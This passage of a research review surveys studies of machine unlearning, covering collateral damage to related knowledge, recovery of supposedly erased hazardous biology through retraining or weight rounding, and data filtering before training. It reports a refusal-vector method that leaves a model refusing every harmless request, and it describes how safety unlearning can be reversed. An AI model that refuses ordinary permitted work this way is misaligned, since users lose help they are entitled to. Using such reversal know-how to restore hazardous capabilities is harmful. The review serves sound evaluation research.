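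They found this both with gradient ascent and with a method that trains a copy of the model to memorise the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights. The unlearning texts used wordings the models had not seen in training, so the difference probably came from how the models stored the facts. However, the models learned these facts in brief extra training, and a subject learned throughout the original training might behave differently.

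The broadest comparison of methods is a study of image-generating models. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen ways of removing a concept such as "horse" while keeping neighbours such as "donkey". They estimated the overlap between a target concept and its neighbours as the share of the target's activations that lie close to those of a neighbour. The overlap was 0.89 for dogs, whose neighbours include puppies and labradors, and 0.27 for castles.

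None of the thirteen methods both erased the target thoroughly and preserved its neighbours. STEREO, an aggressive method, scored steadily lower on preserving neighbours as overlap rose, from 32.0 for castles to 1.8 for dogs. SEOT, a gentler method, averaged 85.1 on this score but often failed to suppress the target when a prompt implied it without naming it. For example, a prompt for a jockey at a racetrack may still produce a horse.

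The paper also offers a proof that some damage is unavoidable. If $\kappa$ is the overlap, $\varepsilon$ the highest remaining chance that the target appears, and $L$ a limit on how sharply the images respond to changes in activations, the average change to other concepts' activations is at least

$$\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

The proof assumes that thorough erasure must move every activation in the target's region by some minimum distance, including the activations it shares with neighbours. That may be too strict, because the region covers averaged activations at a single layer, and a model could process two prompts differently even if those averages are similar. Overlap also seems to be only part of the cause. Castles had the least overlap of the five main targets, yet STEREO preserved their neighbours far less well than SEOT preserved neighbours on average.

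### Changing the words

If unlearning harms a neighbouring subject because it shares knowledge with the target, the model should still be able to answer questions from distant subjects, whatever words they contain. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* tests this with MMLU questions in which "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the biology forget set, replaces one of the wrong answers. This should make most questions easier, since "SARS-CoV-2" is an implausible answer to an algebra problem, for example.

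Zephyr-7B did much worse on the altered questions after unlearning. Its accuracy reportedly fell by 19.0% with RMU, 30.2% with the variant Adaptive RMU, and 27.8% to 58.4% with six combinations based on preference optimisation, including NPO. Solving an algebra problem does not require virology, so overlap between the two subjects is a poor explanation. The paper compares the effect to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model. Unlearning has trained the model to respond abnormally to certain words, even when they are irrelevant to the question.

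The size of this effect depends on the settings. With RMU, accuracy on the altered questions was lower for larger values of $c$, the length of the vector to which RMU steers the forget-set activations. The original model and its overlaps were the same each time, so this part of the loss must come from the method.

The paper also reduced the damage by adding random noise to the retain-set activations that the unlearned model has to match. This recovered about a third of the lost accuracy for RMU and about 82% for Adaptive RMU, while WMDP scores stayed roughly the same. Its theory predicts that the repair will be incomplete. Suppose the trigger word disturbs the activations with noise of variance $\eta$, and the method adds noise of variance $\nu$ during unlearning. If $g$ and $g'$ are the gradients of the error for the ordinary and the altered question, the chance that the repair cancels the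 effect is about

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\left(1+\frac{\lVert g'\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)^{-1}\right]$$

With equal variances and equal gradients, this is about 35%. More noise raises it toward 50% but never above, and in practice too much noise made the model worse again.

A trigger of this kind could explain much of the virology collapse under RMU, because virology questions are full of virus names. To test this, researchers would need to ask those questions without the technical terms. They would also need to insert an equally odd but harmless term, such as a mineral name, into ordinary questions to see how much any strange word disturbs the model.

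The losses from unlearning can depend as much on the form of a question as on its vocabulary. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies and on questions about some of the people. They then used gradient ascent to remove the answers to questions about certain people's employers. In a model of 20 million parameters, performance on people who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set fell by 25% when the model answered questions about them, but by only 10% when it completed sentences from their biographies.

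If the model had lost the facts themselves, both scores should have fallen by about the same amount. Much of the damage was evidently to its ability to answer questions. The model uses that ability for questions about everyone in the dataset, so the damage does reflect shared structure of a kind, but that structure is a way of retrieving facts, not the facts themselves.

### Side effects that depend on the target vector

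RMU usually steers forget-set activations towards a random vector. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, instead used vectors that represent concepts, such as refusal or truthfulness. To find one, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish activations with the concept from activations without it, and took the classifier's direction as a unit vector $w$. They then trained the model to move each forget-set activation $h_0$ to

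$$h_0 + c\,w$$

while leaving the retain-set activations where they were. The table shows the effect of using a refusal vector on Llama-3-8B. All figures are percentages.

| Model | WMDP | MMLU | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.7 | 63.8 | 3.8 |
| Unlearned with a random vector | 34.0 | 62.7 | 4.8 |
| Unlearned with a refusal vector | 31.8 | 62.5 | 100.0 |

The two unlearned models score almost the same on WMDP and MMLU, but one of them refuses every harmless request. Both were made from the same original model with the same forget and retain sets, so the refusals cannot come from losing hazardous knowledge. Unlearning aimed at pathogen papers and similar texts can therefore also affect how a model responds to ordinary requests. The retain set was Wikipedia text, which may have done little to preserve the model's behaviour in conversation.

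The choice of vector can even make unlearning appear to improve a model. Qwen2.5-7B solved 10.1% of GSM8K's arithmetic problems with no examples in the prompt. After unlearning with a vector derived from prompts containing five worked examples, it solved 47.2%. With a random vector, it solved 6.8%. The original model solved 81.8% when the prompt included the examples, so the vector had mainly brought out an ability the model already had. Peng, Fang and Sun would have to rule out effects like this to support their suggestion that losing facts improves reasoning.

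Random vectors can also do harm. In one run, Mistral-7B gave unusable answers for 93% of the positive reviews it had to classify, while the original model gave none.

### Sparing what facts have in common

Some damage may occur because the method disrupts everything the model uses to recall a fact, including ideas shared with thousands of other facts. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, give the example of "The capital of France is Paris". A model can become less likely to answer "Paris" because it loses that fact, but also because it loses the meaning of "capital" or the expectation that an answer follows "is".

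The arithmetic of a weight update explains why this happens. For a single token, the update to a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the activation $a$ that enters the matrix and the gradient $g$ on its output side. If another fact has activation $a'$ and gradient $g'$, a small unlearning step of size $\eta$ raises its prediction error by about

$$\eta\,(a\cdot a')\,(g\cdot g')$$

Unlearning therefore leaves the other fact intact if either its activations or its gradients have nothing in common with the target's. Sondej and Yang found that in Llama-3.2-1B, unlearning the fact about Paris disrupted "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as the Paris fact itself. It disrupted simple chemistry facts, such as salt containing sodium, at most 10% as strongly.

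CIR removes the common part before computing the update:

1. Run the forget set through the model and record the activations and gradients at each MLP block.
2. Find the average activation and the main directions in which activations vary, and do the same for the gradients. Sondej and Yang used 24 directions for activations and 36 for gradients.
3. Subtract the components along the average and those directions.
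4. Compute the weight update from what is left.

Suppose that each fact's activation has a component of 0.96 in a direction common to both facts and 0.28 in a direction of its own, and that the gradients split in the same way. The ordinary update then disrupts the second fact about 85% as strongly as the first, close to the result for Madrid. If CIR removes the common directions, the update no longer affects the second fact. However, it has to be about 13 times as long to have the same effect on the target, because it can use only the small components specific to that fact.

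Sondej and Yang tested CIR on hazardous knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B, stopping when the prediction error on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Under the same limit, gradient difference and circuit breaking lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, so Sondej and Yang allowed those methods a rise of 3%. Even with this advantage, circuit breaking reduced accuracy on the biology questions only one-eightieth as much as CIR did, measured after an attempt to retrain the model. The ratio is less impressive than it sounds because circuit breaking must have lowered accuracy by only about one point or less, given that no score can fall by more than 100 points.

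Wikipedia text is also a weak test of whether harmless virology survived. The capital cities are a more direct test of neighbouring knowledge, though a much smaller one. Sondej and Yang used a third fact, that Rome is the capital of Italy, to predict which parts of the update would do harm. The damage to the Madrid fact was 33% of the intended effect on a reworded version of the Paris fact when they blocked individual weights, but 5% when they blocked whole rows and columns of the weight matrix.

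The facts about capitals clearly share structure, but most of the resulting damage was avoidable. An imprecise method can damage neighbouring facts that overlap with the target in this way, but their loss isn't inevitable. Some overlap may be harder to avoid. Two facts about viral replication may share a specific idea, and if CIR removed that idea from the update, it would spare the target as well.

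### Does it help to know where the knowledge is?

One natural way to fix a crude method is to find the weights that store the target and change only those. The evidence for this approach is mixed. Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues found in 2025 that successful unlearning does not causally depend on targeting the weights that localisation methods select, according to *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026). One possible reason is that those methods pick the wrong weights, since nobody knows the right ones in an ordinary model.

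The choice of localisation method may also matter. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Phillip Guo and colleagues distinguish components that look up a fact from those that later extract it to produce an answer. Common localisation techniques select the components with the greatest effect on the output, which can be the extraction components. Guo and colleagues hypothesised that editing the lookup components works better, because if only the extraction components are edited, other parts of the model might still extract the fact in a different way.

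Boglioni and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing in advance which weights would store the knowledge. They continued training models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. Three groups supplied the forget set and the other three supplied the retain set, so the model had learned the two sets of details in different weights.

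To measure precision, they gave each weight a score for how much, or in what direction, unlearning had changed it. They then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups scored higher than one from elsewhere. This probability is 0.5 if the method didn't distinguish the two sets of weights and 1 if it distinguished them perfectly. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, suppressed email addresses well in the smaller model but scored 0.515. Two methods that try to locate knowledge before unlearning it were no more precise.

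Boglioni and colleagues also ran simple gradient ascent with a retain term and allowed it to change only the correct weights. Its precision was 0.915. It caused slightly more forgetting than SimNPO, preserved the retain set well and did less harm to general ability. A basic method can therefore work well if its changes are limited to the correct weights. But Boglioni and colleagues concede that an ordinary model may not store a subject in any one place. These models did so only because of their unusual training.

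In their preliminary experiments, some methods did badly when the forget set and the retain set contained the same type of detail, such as email addresses, so the main experiments always used different types. AlphaEdit, one of the methods that target particular components, could not separate similar data at all, and stronger settings damaged both sets almost equally. Shared storage is an unlikely cause, because the model had learned the two sets in different weights. More likely, the methods responded to the questions' common format or damaged the mechanisms the model uses to answer them.

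### Can brief training repair the damage?

A model cannot learn virology from articles about music. If its virology score recovers after a little training on such articles, the knowledge must still have been there, and unlearning had only disturbed the model's use of it.

The closest evidence is about the facts targeted for unlearning, not the related knowledge lost with them. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger showed in 2024 that models could recover supposedly unlearned facts after training on different facts. Sondej and Yang suggest this happens because unlearning breaks harmless biological concepts that many facts depend on, and training on other biology repairs them. If they are right, harmless virology should recover in the same way, but this is still a conjecture. Ko and colleagues restored many lost answers, but they trained the model on questions it had failed, so it may have relearned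 some of the answers.

Quick recovery could still be consistent with overlap, because a shared concept can be damaged and then restored. To help distinguish the possibilities, researchers could train one copy of the damaged model on text about music, a second on general biology that does not answer the virology questions, and a third on virology text that does. Recovery after training on music would suggest that unlearning had disturbed the model in some general way. If music failed but general biology worked, the more likely cause would be damage to concepts that virology shares with the target. If only the virology text worked, the model had probably lost the facts themselves.

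## Is the removed knowledge gone or only suppressed?

After unlearning, a model that fails every question about a subject may still hold the answers in its weights. In that case, unlearning has only suppressed the knowledge by keeping it from reaching the output. If the knowledge were gone, the model would have to learn the subject again as if it were new.

Suppose a model advises people with colds not to take antibiotics. It may reach this advice by recalling that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics act on bacteria. After a developer trains the model to unlearn microbiology, it can no longer say what antibiotics act on, but it still gives the right advice. If unlearning only blocked answers to direct questions, the model may still recall both facts in its middle layers and use them, so the correct advice doesn't show that it can reason about treatment without microbiology.

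Something similar happened when Wang, Fan and colleagues applied RMU to reasoning models. Some of the written reasoning traces still contained relevant knowledge, although the final answers were close to guessing.

Intact reasoning after suppression therefore shows only that a model can stop expressing one subject and still express others, which Key Space Detection also achieved by putting a gate on the output. It doesn't show that the model can reason without the suppressed knowledge. Suppression weakens conclusions about neighbouring knowledge less. If ordinary virology fails along with the target, the two still share something, even if only the vocabulary that triggers the scrambling.

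### Lost memories and inaccessible ones

Neuropsychologists faced the same problem with patients. In 1979, Warrington and Shallice described a patient who often could not read a word but could still tell what kind of thing it referred to. They argued that the patient still had the knowledge but could not reach it from print. They proposed consistency as one way to distinguish lost knowledge from poor access. A patient who has lost a piece of knowledge should fail on it every time, while a patient with poor access may fail one day and succeed the next. Brenda Rapp and Alfonso Caramazza later objected that nobody had a theory of storage and access detailed enough to predict such signs.

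Rewording a question is a better test of whether a model can still access knowledge than repeating it, because a model can give the same answer every time it receives the same prompt. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, mention that Aengus Lynch and colleagues recovered some of the missing information from the model that Eldan and Russinovich had tried to make forget Harry Potter. They used several methods, one of which was changing the format of the questions.

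An older sign of hidden memory is that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and timed how long he took to learn them again. If the first learning takes time $t_1$ and the second takes $t_2$, the savings are

$$\frac{t_1 - t_2}{t_1}$$

and any savings above zero suggest that some trace of the list had survived. In the 1970s Thomas Nelson found savings even for items that people no longer recognised.

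Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut reported a related effect in an artificial network in 1987. They taught it a set of associations and then a second set, which disrupted the first. When they retrained the network on part of the first set, its recall of the rest improved as well. Each association depended on many weights, so the changes that repaired some associations also undid damage to others.

A toy model shows how this works and how much it depends on the kind of damage. As in the earlier toy model, the score on a fact is the dot product of the weights with a vector of length 1 that represents the fact. Damage moves the weights from $w_0$ to $w_0 + d$. Retraining on some facts until the model gets them right removes the part of $d$ that lies in those facts' directions. If $d$ is random and the facts are random vectors, retraining on $k$ facts in a model with $n$ weights lowers the average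 squared error on every other fact by a share of

$$\frac{k}{n}$$

so retraining on 50 facts in a model with 200 weights repairs a quarter of the squared error on the rest.

Recovery is far greater if the damage lies along a direction shared by all the facts. Suppose, as in the earlier CIR example, that each fact has a component of 0.96 in the shared direction and 0.28 in a direction of its own. Retraining on a single fact then restores 92% of what every other fact lost. The same retraining would teach none of the other facts to a model that had never learned them, as long as the answer to one fact gives no clue to another.

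### Why relearning speed is hard to interpret

The simplest relearning test trains the unlearned model on the forget set and measures how quickly its score recovers. The test's main weakness is that a capable model may learn the material quickly whether or not it once knew it. For example, a model that knows English and general biology can pick up a new fact about a virus from a few examples. Ebbinghaus knew his original learning time, $t_1$, but a researcher seldom knows how long a language model would have taken to learn the same facts for the first time, given everything else it knows. A control model never trained on those facts can supply that figure. Deeb and Roger point out that without such a control, there is no reliable baseline for deciding how many training steps indicate hidden knowledge. Slow relearning is also ambiguous, because some unlearning methods are designed to make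 further training harder.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) report some of the largest recoveries in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They used gradient ascent to carry out 100 removal requests in a row on Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model. The texts to be removed were computer code and abstracts of research papers. They then briefly trained the model on the whole forget set. The table gives percent accuracy on the forget set and, after the slash, on the retain set.

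| Learning rate of unlearning | Original | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 78.9 / 65.5 | 16.8 / 14.4 | 80.8 / 65.2 |
| 0.000005 | 78.9 / 65.5 | 9.1 / 6.2 | 80.0 / 65.0 |
| 0.00003 | 78.9 / 65.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.1 / 1.8 |

The forget-set recoveries prove little on their own, because the relearning data contained the removed texts. Some new learning probably occurred, since accuracy ended above its original level, and with another method it ended 4.9 points above. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have improved the model's representations, but extra training on the test material is a simpler explanation.

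The retain-set recoveries are better evidence. At the middle learning rate, accuracy on retained text fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, then returned to 65.0% after training on the forget set alone. The model cannot have relearned the retained texts from data that did not include them, so nearly all of this collateral loss was a failure to use what the model still had. The training may have repaired something general, such as the ability to predict this kind of text at all.

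At the highest learning rate, the model was ruined and did not recover. Accuracy right after unlearning barely distinguishes it from the two models that recovered, since 9% and 0% both look like total failure, but the activations distinguish them better. For each layer, Xu and colleagues took the plane formed by the two main directions in which the original activations vary and measured how far the average activation had moved in that plane. Averaged over all layers, the distance on the forget set was about 133 for the ruined model and about 12 and 10 for the other two.

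### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger found a way to do without the missing baseline. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model trained on the world's texts would have ended up with slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the date only if this difference has vanished too. With $\theta$ for the trained weights, $U$ for the unlearning procedure and $Y$ for the correct answer, the condition is

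$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so they estimate it indirectly:

1. Collect facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts (628 questions).
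4. Test it on the other fifth (157 questions).

The retraining cannot have taught the model the facts in the last group. If the model now gets them right, they must have been in the weights all along.

The 2024 test used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods, which were RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training the model on wrong answers. The facts were event years, MMLU questions, WMDP questions with little overlap, and random birthdays of invented people, which the model had to be taught first. The *recovery rate* is the unlearned model's accuracy on facts not used in retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, provided that unlearning had lowered the score on retained material by no more than 5%.

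The recovery rate isn't corrected for chance, so it overstates recovery somewhat. If the original model scored 70% on a four-option test, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, or 81% of the accuracy above chance. A model that had lost all the knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 36%. Deeb and Roger also chose the best result from several learning rates and training lengths, which raises the reported scores. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% under the same procedure, about six points above chance. Neither problem is large enough to change the conclusion that most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

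They repeated the test on the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, and again recovered most of the lost accuracy. A little training on some WMDP questions restored the model's answers to others, which greatly weakens the comparison between this model and J.B.R.

Stronger unlearning made little difference. Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the event years so strongly that accuracy on facts the model was meant to retain fell to 25%, which is chance, but retraining still recovered much of the target knowledge. Unlearning can evidently suppress almost all of a model's knowledge while erasing little of it, so a large loss of accuracy on other facts is poor evidence that any knowledge has been removed.

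For the birthdays, however, the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, not much better than guessing, though it stayed high after RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in brief extra training are more superficial and easier to erase. If so, TOFU and similar tests may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for a subject that appeared throughout the model's training.

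They also used the birthdays to check that retraining can detect hidden knowledge. They taught the facts to the first half of the layers, froze those layers, and let unlearning change only the second half, so the knowledge had to stay in the first. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays quickly raised it to 83%.

A low score after retraining would still not prove that the knowledge was removed, because a model might suppress each fact by a separate mechanism. The method also works only for facts, because it requires two groups of knowledge where relearning one doesn't help with the other, and nobody can divide programming that way. It therefore can't settle whether the copies of Llama-2 that stopped writing programs in Zhao and colleagues' study had lost the skill.

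### One mechanism for many facts

Retraining on one group of facts might restore another because the same mechanism suppresses both. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, 2025) propose that unlearning adds such a mechanism, an inhibitor that responds to the whole forget set and blocks the answers. Any training that switches it off for some facts would switch it off for all of them. This corresponds to the toy model in which the damage lies in one common direction.

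To test this, they built a method that should create several inhibitors. They divided the forget set into groups A, B and C. They first unlearned A while protecting B and C, then unlearned A and B while protecting C, and finally unlearned all three. Retraining on B should disable the inhibitors that cover B but leave the first, which covers only A, intact.

In a small classification task with two groups, A and B, ordinary unlearning lowered accuracy on A from 100% to 2%, and retraining on B raised it back to 93%. After layered unlearning, the same retraining raised it to only 30%. Retraining on A still restored B, as the theory predicts, because nothing had suppressed B separately. Layered unlearning had a similar one-way effect when used with RMU in Zephyr-7B. In the small task, retraining also restored much less when the groups were far apart, so recovery depends partly on how much the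 facts overlap.

The layered model did better on the relearning test, but some of the knowledge it appeared to have lost was only better suppressed. When Qian and colleagues retrained on ordinary text instead of multiple-choice questions, accuracy on the untouched groups rose by a further 5% on average for ordinary RMU and by a further 6% to 10% for the layered version.

### Recovery after unrelated training

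Researchers can only infer from test scores whether a fact has survived unlearning in a language model. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used networks small enough to inspect directly. Each network had two layers and learned to recognise whether any of several conditions held, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". Each condition, or clause, stands for one piece of knowledge, and its encoding is visible in the weights of the first layer.

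They erased one clause by gradient ascent, by subtracting a task vector (the weight change that strengthens the clause), or by distilling the old network into a new one using only the other clauses. They then trained the resulting network for up to 60 passes through one of three kinds of data. The table gives the median number of passes before the network recognised 80% of the cases that satisfied the erased clause.

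| Method of erasure | Trained on the erased clause | Trained on all clauses | Trained on the other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs never recovered) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 17 | Never recovered | Never recovered |

After unlearning with gradient ascent or task vectors, the clause often came back even though the training data never included it. This happened because unlearning had hardly changed the pattern of the first-layer weights. Their cosine distance from the original was at most 0.017, compared with about 1 for the distilled networks, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle.

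To test whether the weights had returned by chance, Kodama and colleagues measured how much of the weights' movement during recovery lay along the line of the earlier erasure. The share was at least 0.96 after unrelated training, whereas movement in a random direction would average about 0.42 for a clause with four variables. Training on the other clauses therefore reversed the erasure, probably because the network can recognise those clauses more easily with its original weights.

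The distilled network never learned the erased clause from examples, so it also provides a rough baseline for savings. It took 17 passes to learn the clause, compared with 7 after gradient ascent, a saving of 59%. The saving for the task vector was 41%. The baseline is imperfect because the distilled network could not learn the clause at all from the full data mixture, which included it. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the other clauses had already taken up the network's weights and left little room for another. Slow relearning may therefore result from a lack of room as well as from missing knowledge.

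The unrelated data in this experiment had the same form as the erased clause, and form turns out to matter a good deal in language models. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, taught a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters about TOFU's 200 invented authors and made it forget ten of them. They tested whether it could still give those authors' full names, after further training on one of two sets:

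- Questions about the same ten authors that did not ask for their names, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born.
- Questions that asked for the full names of other authors, in nearly the same words as the test questions.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set restored none of the missing names, however long it continued, even though the set contains them. Training on the second set, which contains none of the names, quickly brought them back. After NPO and SCRUB, training on text with similar wording also restored more than training on text about the same topic.

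To find out why, Yoon and colleagues took the answers that give the forgotten authors' full names, divided each into its standard phrasing ("The full name of the author is") and the name itself, and compared the average prediction error on the two parts:

$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{L_{\text{phrasing}}}{L_{\text{name}}}$$

The answers all used nearly the same phrasing, but each gave a different name. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so gradient ascent was suppressing the phrasing more than the name. Training on other authors' names repaired the phrasing, and the model then gave the suppressed names again.

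The finding also changes how to read an earlier benchmark, BLUR, which reported that training on a related topic restores more of the removed knowledge than training on an unrelated one. BLUR's related datasets were larger, so models trained on them for more steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the best score along the way, most of the difference disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless filler text ("Lorem ipsum") restored about as much as descriptions of the characters.

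Yoon and colleagues then reworded the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning. The loss ratio settled near 1, and after 50 unlearning steps the names no longer returned. The model also kept more of its knowledge about the other 190 authors, with an average score of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.16. Some of the collateral loss in the original run had therefore come from training the model against a phrase that all the authors shared. A scientific subject that the model learned from thousands of different sentences might behave differently.

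This slightly complicates Deeb and Roger's test, because they retrained and tested the model on questions in the same multiple-choice format. Some of the recovery may have come from restoring the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions. The facts must still have been in the weights, but part of the original drop in score may have had little to do with them.

### Does rounding the weights bring knowledge back?

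Companies often compress a model before release using *quantisation*, which rounds each weight so that it can be stored with fewer bits. A 4-bit weight can take at most 16 values. Relearning tests always carry some risk of teaching the model something, but rounding its weights adds no information about any subject, so any knowledge that returns after rounding must already have been in the model.

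*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) first reported that this happens, and explained it by the small size of the changes that unlearning makes. For a block of weights whose largest value is $w_{\max}$, rounding to $N$ bits typically uses steps of

$$\Delta = \frac{w_{\max}}{2^{N-1} - 1}$$

If $w_{\max}$ is 0.07 and $N$ is 4, the step is 0.01. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.0312 to 0.0318, both values round to 0.03. *QUAIL* (2026) likewise explains that when this happens to most of the weights, the rounded version of the unlearned model is nearly identical to the rounded version of the original.

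The largest recoveries are of knowledge from news articles. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after unlearning, Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters kept about 13% of the target knowledge at full precision but about 54% after rounding to 4 bits. Their scores for knowledge of the news articles before and after rounding are below.

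| Method | Target knowledge | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL term | 27.1, 50.9 | 23.1, 45.8 |
| NPO alone | 0.0, 25.4 | 0.0, 27.9 |
| NPO with a KL term | 36.6, 53.7 | 33.3, 48.8 |

Retained knowledge rose about as much as target knowledge. Much of the collateral loss in these models was therefore also reversible, so it cannot mean that the model had stored the two sets of articles together and lost both. Gradient ascent alone left nothing to recover, but it had also destroyed the model's ability to use the retained articles.

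Other results are much less dramatic:

- *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of WMDP knowledge at 8 or 4 bits for the unlearning method it proposes, though 4-bit rounding lowered general performance somewhat.
- *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also tests its own method. After 4-bit rounding, the score for target knowledge rose from 19.4 to 28.8 on news but fell from 30.9 to 25.5 on books.
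- *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that 4-bit rounding made most unlearned models do worse on all its measures, while 8-bit models stayed closer to full precision. Gradient ascent again kept the target knowledge suppressed at 4 bits.
- Xu and colleagues found that quantisation could not restore models whose general performance had collapsed, although relearning could.

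*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied the unlearning of hazardous biology in Llama-3.1-8B and found that typical changes to a weight were 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap between 4-bit values. Rounding to 4 bits raised accuracy by at most five to seven percentage points (the paper gives both figures), although nearly all the lost accuracy should have returned if rounding erased such small changes. Some methods kept their effect after rounding, but across 94 experiments these methods had typically lowered accuracy on the target by only 1.6 points before rounding.

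The usual explanation leaves out weights near a rounding boundary. If weights are spread evenly, a change of one fiftieth of a step (the gap between allowed values) pushes about one weight in fifty over a boundary, and rounding then moves that weight by a whole step. The average change per weight is the same as before rounding, but it is concentrated in fewer weights. In a model with billions of weights, a good part of the unlearning could survive this way, which would fit the small recoveries in biology.

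A finding by Wang and colleagues may explain the larger recoveries. When the weights move in random directions, the forget term changes much more sharply than the retain term. Unlearning seems to have moved the weights into a narrow region where the model fails on the target, and any large enough disturbance can push them out. If so, recovery should depend on how narrow that region is, and therefore on the method and the data. That could explain why the studies disagree, but nobody has compared all these methods on the same model and the same facts. Until someone does, recovery after rounding is good evidence that the knowledge was only suppressed, but we can conclude little about removal when the knowledge doesn't recover.

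### Has any method removed knowledge?

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the best candidate for removing knowledge rather than suppressing it combined gradient ascent and a retain term with WAGLE, a technique that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and training on unrelated text then raised it only to 31.5%. With milder settings, accuracy fell to 37.8%, and training on half of the retain set raised it to 46.9%.

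Xu and colleagues are right to be cautious in calling this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". They used weaker relearning data here than in their main experiments, where a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. Accuracy on the retain set had also fallen by 10 to 14 points, so the loss was not very selective. Retraining on part of the forget set and measuring accuracy on independent facts from the rest would be a much harder test.

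Sadhu and colleagues try to detect removal without any retraining. They first estimate how much each connection in the model contributes to the correct answers, and pick out the circuit that contributes most. If $s_e(\theta)$ is the contribution of connection $e$ before unlearning and $s_e(\theta')$ its contribution afterwards, their measure is

$$\frac{\sum_e |s_e(\theta) - s_e(\theta')|}{\sum_e |s_e(\theta)|}$$

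A value near 0 means the circuit still works as before, so something else must be blocking the answer. A value near 1 or above is meant to show that unlearning has dismantled the circuit. Their own method, which restricts its changes to the circuit and makes each one large enough to survive rounding, scored 1.14 on hazardous biology. But the score was still 0.74 when they changed randomly chosen weights instead, so the measure also responds to damage in the wrong place. An early layer that scrambles the activations could change these contributions too, even if the later weights still held the facts.

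Nearly all of these language models have between 6 and 8 billion parameters. Relearning speed will probably be even harder to interpret in larger models, which tend to learn new facts from fewer examples. Deeb and Roger's test depends less on learning speed, but a stronger model can infer more facts from the ones it was just trained on. The two groups of facts would therefore have to be more strictly independent.

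## What happens when the subject is kept out during training?

The surest way to produce a model without knowledge of a subject is to leave the subject out of its training text. There is then nothing to remove or suppress, so most doubts about hidden knowledge disappear. No unlearning method has damaged the model either, so if it does worse in other subjects, the missing text is probably the cause. In the main experiment of this kind, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without hazardous biology in the training text.

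### Models that never learned the biology

Each model was trained in two phases, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens, half of which came from sources such as research papers, Wikipedia and collections of instructions with answers. The strong filter removed every flagged document, while the weak filter kept the harmless ones in the second phase. The filtered models were trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens in total. The table gives accuracy in percent.

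| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, without easily guessed questions | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

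When the test hid the options, the strong-filter model did no better than guessing, and the weak-filter model's above-chance accuracy was 84% lower than the unfiltered model's. On the multiple-choice version, the reductions were only 42% and 50%.

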